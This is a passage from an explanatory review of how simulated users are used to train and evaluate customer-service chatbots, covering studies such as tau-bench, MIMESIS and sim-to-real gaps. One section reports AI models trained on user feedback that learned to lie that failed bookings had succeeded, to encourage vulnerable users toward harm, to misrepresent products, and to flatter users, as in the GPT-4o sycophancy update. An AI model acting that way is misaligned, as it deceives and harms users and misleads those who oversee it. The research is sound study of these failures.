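The most direct measure is whether a chatbot fails as often with simulated users as with real ones. Zhu and colleagues compared failure rates for 14 versions of their chatbot. With a simulator trained only on real sessions, simulated and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.53. They then trained the simulator against a discriminator that they replaced after each round, and the correlation rose to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after three. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, with only 14 versions, the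 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.53 and 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82.

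## Training a chatbot against simulated users

If a simulated customer is too patient, a chatbot tested on it will score too high. Training a chatbot with that customer does more harm, because the chatbot adapts to it and can come to rely on patience that real people don't have.

### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a typical form of the training loop. Applied to the customer with the broken kettle, it works like this:

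1. Give the simulator an intent, such as getting a refund, and hide it from the assistant.
2. Let the two models exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a limit, which was five user messages in this study.
3. Have a judge, usually another language model, score the whole conversation.
4. Run several conversations with the same intent and compare each score with the group's average.
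5. Adjust the assistant so that its replies in above-average conversations become more likely and its replies in below-average ones less likely. Leave the simulator as it is.
6. Go on to the next intent.

The comparison within a group is the central idea of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method behind most of the results below. In its usual form:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

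If four conversations score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The assistant's replies in the best conversation get an advantage of 1.4, and those in the worst get −1.4. If all four conversations score 6, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that customer.

### Why the assistant can learn the simulator's habits

Reinforcement learning needs a transition function, the rule that determines what situation follows an action. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is its reply. The only thing left to determine is what the user writes next:

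P(next situation | conversation so far, reply) = P(next user message | conversation so far, reply)

In reinforcement learning terms, the user, real or simulated, is the transition function, because the user's reply determines the next state of the conversation. Training optimizes the assistant's average conversation score with simulated users, but the company needs a high average score with real people, which training doesn't measure.

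Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot needs four details before it can issue a refund, and can ask for them all at once or one at a time. The simulated customer always answers everything, so asking all at once succeeds 95% of the time. Asking one at a time succeeds 90% of the time because some conversations reach the message limit. Real customers often answer one question out of four and then give up, so with them asking all at once succeeds 55% of the time and asking one at a time succeeds 75% of the time. Training against the simulated customer will teach the chatbot to ask all at once, and its success rate will fall from 95% in training to 55% after launch.

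Simulated users can also do some of the assistant's work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a person building a desktop application with a simulator called Terra on the same task. The person complains that the display is "just like not updating", while Terra names the file and the faulty calls to fix first. Across the application tasks, Terra's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as people's. An assistant trained with such a user would get little practice at diagnosing a fault from a vague complaint.

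### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

Suh and colleagues propose evaluating a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it performs with people. They trained the same small assistant, based on Qwen2.5-3B, separately with each of four simulators built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three simulators were prompted to play a user: a basic version, one that started from a real user's opening message, and one with added personas such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth on the human side of WildChat conversations, as UserLM's developers had done. The judges, their instructions and the training method stayed the same, so the simulator was the only planned difference between the assistants.

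The team then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations with real users. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 things a good final reply should do, and three language models not used in the training checked the assistants' replies against it. In a separate test, each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench checklist items satisfied | Score with the basic role-play user | Score with the fine-tuned user | People's choices in its favour over the untrained assistant |
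|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Role-play from a real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | not tested |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-play user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points out of 100, but people showed no detectable preference for the trained assistant. A developer who looked only at the training score would have concluded that the training was very successful.

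The last column comes from 283 people recruited online. Each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and wrote at least five messages. Two unnamed assistants answered each message side by side, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Participants also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with basic role-play in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Both advantages are modest but larger than the 95% margins of error, which are about four points.

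Because both assistants answered the same conversation, neither could send it off course alone, so the test may understate how much they would differ in separate conversations. The test also covered only writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer than on understanding the user.

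WildBench is somewhat biased toward the fine-tuned simulator, because its tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training data. The assistant trained with that simulator beat the untrained one in 68% of comparisons on WildBench, ten points more than in the human test. The human test is better evidence because it had no such connection to the training data.

Switching the role-playing persona simulator to a newer, larger model (32 billion parameters) raised the checklist score only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which could be chance. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulators from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised it from 60.7% to 64.8%. All of these models are small by current standards, and the study didn't train a chatbot with a frontier model as the simulated user.

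Suh and colleagues suggest testing a new assistant with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for testing with people. But in their table, the assistant trained with basic role-play gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulated user, which was not used in its training, and gained nothing with people. The judges in that simulator test had also supplied the training scores, so the assistant may have learned what those judges score highly. Testing with other simulators did correctly rank the two assistants that people compared, so it seems more useful for choosing between assistants than for establishing that either has improved.

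### MIMESIS and its coaching notes

*MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta, reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with people, but 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the customer.

The researchers trained their replacement simulator, a model with 9 billion parameters, in three stages. It first learned to predict people's messages in ordinary conversations. They then trained it on ThoughtTrace, a collection of conversations in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. This stage was meant to teach the simulator to produce a private thought before each public message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks, including customer-support conversations in which the simulator had to show one of 13 awkward habits. These include judging the answer by criteria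 it hasn't mentioned, gradually raising its demands, and not cooperating when asked to clarify. The reward fell if the simulator described the habit instead of acting it out.

The team then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. The practice tasks came from *UserRL* (2025), which offers eight environments, each combining a task with a simulated user. The agent's reward measured how well it performed the task, not how satisfied the simulated user appeared.

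A second version of the training also used the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coaching model read the agent's reply, the simulated user's unspoken reaction and the next message, and wrote a short note on how the reply could have been better. The agent's original reply was then scored twice, with and without the note in view, and each token in it received a weight:

weight = sigmoid(β × (log P(token | conversation and note) − log P(token | conversation)))

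The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the weight depends on the change in a word's probability. Suppose β is 1, the kettle customer has lost her order number, and the note is a suggestion to ask for her email address. If the note doubles the probability of the word "email" in the chatbot's reply, that word gets a weight of 0.67, while a word whose probability it halves gets 0.33. Training then makes the highly weighted words more likely in similar situations, and the finished chatbot works without notes. The weights guide the chatbot on individual words, whereas a task reward gives it one number for a long conversation.

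Agents were tested with nine simulated users that had not been used in training. Those trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10 on average, those trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54, and adding the coaching notes raised the score to 31.09. Both improvements appeared with all nine simulated users, and switching from GPT-5.5 to MIMESIS added between 1.46 and 4.55 points. The agents are therefore unlikely to have merely learned MIMESIS's quirks. But all nine simulated users were models, and five were general-purpose models of the kind that had made customer service look too easy. The main results don't include a test of the trained agents with people.

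### A simulator that rates the assistant

In the Google study of latent feedback, Naous and colleagues had the simulated user, rather than a separate judge, supply the reward. Before each message, their simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply: a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the reply followed the instruction, whether the user will criticize or praise it, and a few words of feedback. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation.

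Chat logs don't record such evaluations, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate 238,636 of them as guesses at what users in WildChat conversations had thought. They then fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 3 models to produce both the evaluation and the message. They used the smallest of these models, with 4 billion parameters, to train an assistant based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested the assistant on WildBench.

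| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted model | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted model | The simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | The simulator's rating | 41.4% |

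The clearest benefit of the evaluating simulator is that it removes the need for a separate judge, which cut the computation for a training run by more than half. The gain in quality was small, and an ordinary prompted simulator with a separate judge achieved nearly nine tenths of the total improvement. The researchers ran each finished assistant three times but report only one training run per row of results, so repeating the training could change the order of the trained assistants.

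Suh and colleagues found a much larger difference between prompted and fine-tuned users on the same benchmark. The reason isn't clear. The Google team used smaller models, scored every turn instead of the whole conversation, and started every conversation with a real user's opening message. Starting with a real message also helped the role-play simulator in the Berkeley experiment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the evaluations, was also the final judge in the Google study. If Gemini tends to overrate long, orderly replies, for example, the simulator could learn that bias and pass it on to the assistant, which would then score higher in the final judging. The study used human ratings only to check the simulator's ratings. Across 909 conversations, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the prompted version. That is a clear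 improvement, but the simulator's ratings still account for only about 15% of the variation in how satisfied people were.

### Difficult users don't always make better training

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) is evidence against automatically making simulated users as difficult as real ones. It tested several training schedules with users who withheld information the task required, and none of them served such users better than training with fully informed users did.

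A likely explanation is the way GRPO works. If the kettle customer never reveals anything that identifies her order, the chatbot fails every attempt, the scores are equal, and it has nothing to learn from. If she reveals her email address when asked, some attempts succeed and others fail, and the chatbot learns from the difference to ask. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a more successful experiment of this kind. The method automatically rewrites precise requests as vague ones and rewards the agent for productivity, initiative and fitting the user's preferences. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to.

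### When pleasing the user is the goal

If a simulated user adds two points to every rating, the advantages stay the same, because GRPO calculates them by comparing conversations with each other. For the same reason, a simulator that gives every conversation five out of five is useless for training. High ratings become a problem when they favor replies that don't help people. If the simulator rates a cheerful false promise above an honest apology, the assistant will learn to make false promises.

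In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had an early Llama 3 model try to book tickets for simulated users, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned it. After a few rounds of training on this feedback, the model claimed that bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of their trips, or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking.

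In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. A company checking 50 random conversations would expect to see one of these users. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the behaviour. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

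The researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves, and they concede that the feedback isn't representative of people in every setting. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users reward deception, but it does show that a chatbot can learn to deceive when only a small share of simulated users reward it. In the booking case, ordinary users are enough, as long as they can't see what the assistant did.

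In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same product, had 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini choose between them, and trained the model on the winning pitches. They did not set up these simulated customers to favor deception. In the most informative case, they also trained a Llama model to predict the customers' comments. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's 55.9% of the time, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

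The 14% rise in deceptive marketing given in the paper's summary is correct as a relative increase, but it amounts to about one more misleading pitch in 300. The 6.3% increase in "sales" reported beside it comes from a different training method, and those sales are choices between two texts. Misrepresentation rose proportionally more in the other model, Qwen, which hardly became more persuasive.

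El and Zou also tested the Llama pitches on people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated customers' figure. The result may have carried over to people here, and not from the basic role-play user at Berkeley, because a choice between two finished texts is much simpler to simulate than a conversation. More realistic simulated customers would not have removed the misleading pitches, because neither the people nor the simulated customers could check a claim against the product.

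### Real feedback misleads too

OpenAI had this problem with real users. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

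Tests with people didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the GPT‑4o update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

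OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so the thumbs data may have been only part of the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly objects that most research on sycophancy observes its growth during training on human preferences without separating the possible causes. The paper proposes a training method that prevents the model from agreeing with users more than it did before training.

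So replacing simulated ratings with real ones isn't enough. It is safer to reward something that the user's mood can't change. In the booking example, a program could check whether the ticket exists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant, using rewards of this kind for tool use. When the task is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular songs, a program inspects the database afterwards and gives a reward of 1 if the playlist is right and 0 otherwise.

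For tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a blog post, a judge given the user's hidden intent, like those Suh and colleagues used, is a reasonable substitute. It can at least detect when a contented user has left without getting what he came for. But the simulator's behaviour matters under any reward. In the shop example, a perfectly accurate check of the refund would still have trained the chatbot to ask for four details at once, because the simulated customers did get their refunds.

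### What developers report doing

Technical reports on several open models describe using simulated users in post-training. Unlike in the loop above, the simulated user usually helps write conversations in advance, and the model learns from the finished text.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one of the fuller descriptions of this kind of training. Language models invented personas with different styles and preferences, who talked to thousands of differently configured agents. Another program simulated the agents' tools, including occasional failures. A judge model checked each conversation against a list of criteria for completing the task, and Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2 on the conversations that passed. The report acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity and says that the developers added real environments for running code.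 Those environments make the tools more realistic but not the personas, and the judge did not check whether the simulated users behaved like people.

Keeping only the successful conversations probably removes more of the difficult cases, which here are those with confused or impatient personas. Discarding UserLM-2.0's unusable conversations probably has a similar effect. Counting how many conversations with each persona remain after filtering would show whether this happens.

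*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes controlling how simulated users talk, how willing they are to communicate and how much they disclose, partly to make the tasks harder. The aim was an agent that asks few but good questions. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a different model despite the similar name, one language model generated both sides of a mathematics lesson. The developers then made the teacher the user and the student the assistant. This produces long conversations about mathematics in which the user, unlike most customers, knows the subject and monitors the assistant's progress.

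*Solar Open Technical Report* says that its model scored 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, after training on simulated conversations alone, without any reinforcement learning for that purpose. A language model also plays the customer in that test, so the result is evidence that the trained model learned to deal with simulated customers.

Chang and colleagues at Amazon used a language model as a simulated user that planned each conversation to make the assistant fail, for example by adding instructions, changing earlier ones or introducing distractions. Several other models took turns as the assistant. The team kept 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns, and used reinforcement learning to train its own model on only the reply to the last message. A reply earned a reward if it met every requirement on a list, such as avoiding shellfish because the user had mentioned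 an allergy at the start.

After this stage, which also included 14,000 single requests, the model's score on a test of following instructions over several turns rose from 31.1% to 55.8%. When the team tried adding optional qualities to the lists, the model began to pad its replies to cover as many of them as possible. The simulated user never reacts to the reply in this design, so the assistant can't learn to use charm to get a favorable reaction. The assistant also can't learn what happens three messages after a bad question, and teaching that is the main reason to use a live simulator.

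A company may also get simulated users from someone else's dataset. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) describes a public dataset in which language models played the user, the assistant and the tools, and Chang and colleagues included it in their fine-tuning data. Anyone who fine-tunes on public conversations should find out which model wrote the user's messages. Developers usually don't train the assistant to produce those messages, and the Amazon team didn't either, but the assistant still learns which replies fit that kind of user.

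All these reports concern open models, so they can't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train the assistants they sell.

### Buying a simulator for training

A company that sells simulated users for training should be able to show that they produce better assistants, and the Berkeley experiment is a good template for the test. The buyer trains two copies of the same assistant, one with the vendor's simulator and one with a free alternative, using the same intents, judge and amount of practice for both. People then use both assistants without knowing which is which. For the free alternative, Suh and colleagues have published their simulator and code, and Gul and colleagues' UserLM-2.0 is also available.

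In the Berkeley study, each comparison involved at least 90 people who each made five or more choices, which was enough to detect an advantage of seven or eight points. A customer-service company should count solved problems as well as preferences, since people may prefer an assistant that has told them something false. It should also give each participant only one of the assistants, so that every conversation shows the effects of that assistant's own questions.

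A large number of practice conversations, a good score from a detector of AI-written text or a rising training reward can't replace this test.

A good result also goes out of date, because the simulator learned how people react to the assistants in its training data, and training makes the new assistant less like those. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the latest from May 2024. They suggest retraining simulators as the assistant changes, or starting practice conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. A buyer should therefore ask which assistants the vendor's human data came from, how old the data are, and whether the price includes updates.

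## Evaluating a chatbot with simulated users

A company that trains its chatbot without simulated users may still use them to decide whether it is ready for customers. A high score may mean that the chatbot handles real customers well, or only that the simulated ones were easy to deal with. Researchers can check by having people play the customers in the same test. Two teams have done this with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service chatbots.

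### One customer's request, from instruction to score

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released τ-bench in 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the example of a shop customer named Mei Davis, played by a language model. Her instructions say that she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The test works like this:

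1. The model playing Davis writes to the assistant, which cannot see her instructions.
2. The assistant looks up her order with tools, which are small programs that read or change the shop's database. Davis sees the assistant's messages but not the lookups.
3. The assistant consults the shop's policy, under which customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. It has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell Davis both figures, and process the return.
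4. When the model playing Davis ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome, in which the shop has recorded the return and nothing else. It also searches the assistant's messages for the two figures.

The assistant scores 1 if the database is right and both figures appear, and 0 otherwise. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but an assistant that returned the bottle without asking Davis for the confirmation the policy requires would still pass. The check also works only if the instructions lead to a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, the designers ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the assistant usually failed.

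Since a simulated customer can make the same request again and again, the benchmark also measures reliability:

pass^k = the chance that the assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task

An assistant that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%. Its pass^2 is 54%, because both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. This consistency across repeated attempts would be hard to measure with human users, because they would remember their earlier attempts.

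### Which version is current

The original τ-bench had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2025, τ²-bench added telephone support, in which the simulated customer also has tools and the assistant has to explain how to use them. The current version for testing a finished assistant is τ³-bench, from March 2026, which has 375 tasks according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* says it fixes wrong answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, including many problems reported by outsiders, and adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the seller names the version.

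The older tasks no longer separate the best models well. Sierra says that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of them, but that GPT-5.2 passed only 25.5% of the banking tasks when those were released. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, says that some τ-bench tasks are impossible or have more than one correct outcome, even after revision.

τ³-bench can also test telephone agents, with simulated callers who have accents, interrupt and call from noisy places. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear sound and polite turn-taking, but 26% to 38% under the more realistic conditions. Both sets of results come from simulated callers.

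*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether an AI system can build a service agent from a company's records. It scores the finished agent on conversations with simulated customers that were not available to the system. Agents built by the best system passed 23.9% of these conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents that experts designed.

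### What happened when people took the test

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 original tasks. Three people did each task, producing 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, and the same program checked the results.

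The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. The margin of error on the human figure is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14. (The comparison in *MIMESIS* has the same human figure of 63.6%, so it probably uses these conversations and isn't independent confirmation.)

The gap might be larger with a company's real customers. The participants had written instructions with every detail they needed, and the researchers used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-play or careless survey answers. The screening probably removed some confused customers, whom a real shop would have to serve.

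GPT-4o's messages show why simulated customers can be easier to serve:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed only a name and postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, wrote that it didn't have the order number, and then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight messages, compared with three for GPT-4o.

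Simulated customers also use a larger share of their words at the start of a conversation. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Part of this difference may arise because simulated conversations are shorter, so the first two messages make up more of the whole. But the effect on the test is similar to that of AutoSim's default searcher, whose overly clear queries hid the search engine's failures.

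When something goes wrong, people are more likely to complain than users simulated by GPT-4o, and less likely to suggest a way round the problem. One person told the assistant, "This is ridiculous", whereas GPT-4o tended to offer another email address or change the request. Zhou and colleagues counted complaints in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so their figures don't measure how often a particular error provokes a complaint.

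### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100:

User-Sim Index = the average of the scores for style, information, clarification, reaction to errors, success rates and ratings

The first four compare how often people and simulators do something:

similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller figure ÷ the sum of both figures

For very short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 ÷ (29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. The score for success rates comes from sorting the tasks by difficulty and averaging the gaps between people's and simulators' success rates. The score for ratings measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's.

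People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on the human side of chats, scored 62.0. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialized simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

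A simulator's total score alone doesn't show how accurately it estimates success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9, but the assistant's success rates with it were off by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The difference between groups of people was 8.1 points. A company that wants to estimate success rates may do better with the simulator whose style is less natural.

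Asking a simulated user to behave more realistically didn't help in a small trial. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

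### Customers, simulated customers and the program disagree

The participants also filled in a survey about the assistant, and the researchers had language models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more favorably than the participants did. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale of how human-like the assistant was, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using it again. Its ratings of whether the assistant had completed the task were slightly lower than the participants'.

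The program that checks the database also disagreed with the customers in almost half of the 495 conversations. Customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Sometimes the customers were probably mistaken, since a person may not notice that a refund is wrong. In other cases, the assistant correctly refused a request, which the program counts as a success but the customer may not. Some of the original tasks also had faulty answers. A company should therefore record both whether the assistant did the right thing and whether the customer thought so.

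### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout and also played the simulated customers.

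To choose the 18 tasks by difficulty, the researchers ran the shop tasks five times with simulated customers and picked three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. So the simulation made the assistant look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

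Across the 18 tasks, the assistant succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. This average difference is consistent with Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulation usually overestimates the assistant's performance. The underestimate, which seems to contradict their finding, appears only after the tasks are split by difficulty, and some of it probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues split them.

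If an assistant's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 20%, it will fail all five trial runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the researchers will label the task 0%. Any success with people will then make the simulation seem to have underestimated the assistant. If the assistant was lucky in the trial runs, the simulation will tend to seem to have overestimated it. Running the simulation again on the 18 chosen tasks and using only the new results would remove this bias. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by measuring difficulty as an average over all their simulators.

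The studies also used different assistants, simulators and tasks, so there is no reason to expect errors of the same size. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% on all 115 shop tasks.

### Whose experience the simulation misses

The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table's last column shows the average gap across the six difficulty levels between each group's success rate and the simulated users'.

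| Participants | Success rate | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

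The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, though that comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the white and Black participants.

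The gaps for the smaller groups are less certain. About 40 people in each group did four tasks each, which gives fewer than 30 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulation would show an average gap of roughly seven points from random error. The fit was worst for young Indians and young speakers of African American Vernacular English, but the differences between India, Nigeria and Kenya are too small to rank the countries with confidence.

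Changing the prompt made the simulated customer match some groups better and others worse. Telling it to be less polite reduced the average gap for African American Vernacular English speakers by 4.9 points and for Indians by 6.2, but increased it for Standard American English speakers by 2.4. Giving the customer an Indian name and city improved the match with Indians by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6. A company with a varied customer base should therefore check each important group separately.

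### Forty shoppers and their digital twins

Shopping tasks are harder to score than refunds because they rarely have a single right answer. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to do two tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as choosing a monitor for up to $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build a digital twin of each person, which did the same tasks on the real website.

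Sun and colleagues report that the twins' decisions to buy or not closely matched people's, with an F1 score of 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were right with the share of real purchases that were predicted.) But every participant chose something, so a program that always bought would have scored a perfect 1. Participants only added products to a shopping cart, so the study provides little evidence of whether they would have paid.

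The twin and the person it simulated picked the same product in only 1.3% of pairs. Twins clicked on 1.9 recommended products on average, compared with 1.2 for people, and followed up on related questions six times as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a person's sequence of actions and the twin's was 0.11.

The study lacks a human comparison for those figures. The same person might choose a different monitor a week later, and two people with similar tastes might take different paths. But the twins also had an unfair advantage, because their profiles were based partly on what participants did and said in the same sessions the twins were supposed to reproduce.

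The twins' feedback was similar to people's on whether Rufus was helpful and easy to follow, but it left out most of the complaints. One shopper was annoyed that Rufus had got their gender wrong and suggested men's clothes, and others missed seeing more products at once. The twins mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organized. Yet they were less satisfied with the products they had chosen, rating them 3.97 out of 5 compared with people's 4.5, so simulated ratings aren't always too high. (The paper contradicts itself about whether people or twins were keener on Rufus than on ordinary search.)

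### Finding faults

Simulated users can reveal a fault even if they aren't realistic. If an assistant tells Mei Davis, a simulated user, that she will save $60 by returning a $54.04 bottle, the company has found an error that it can reproduce and fix. The evidence best supports using simulated users to find faults like this.

The company still has to read the conversations to find out whether the assistant or the customer caused each failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and the simulated customer for 40%. With people, they blamed the assistant for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A team that sent every failure with a simulated customer to its engineers would waste much of their time. It would also see too few of the misunderstandings that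 real customers introduce, which a good assistant should be able to resolve.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a simulated customer may overlook a fault or accept it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* examined whether the usual measures of simulator quality detect this behaviour. The researchers deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work, removing their requirements or making them favour one assistant. Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten changes, and their combined scores were higher for the users who approved broken work than for the normal ones.

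The researchers' measures detected all ten changes, but the researchers designed both, so testing the measures on other faults would be fairer. A realism score can also mislead. The normal simulated users talked for longer than people did, so cutting their conversations short made the users look more realistic, even though they no longer had time to check the work.

Simulation is also faster, taking three to five days compared with two to three months for a traditional study, according to *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026). Dakuo Wang, who led the shopping study, recommends using digital twins first to remove obvious faults, and people once the product is nearly ready. Bhatia wrote the piece for Prolific, which sells access to human participants and supplied those in the study, but using twins before people makes sense regardless.

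### Ranking assistants

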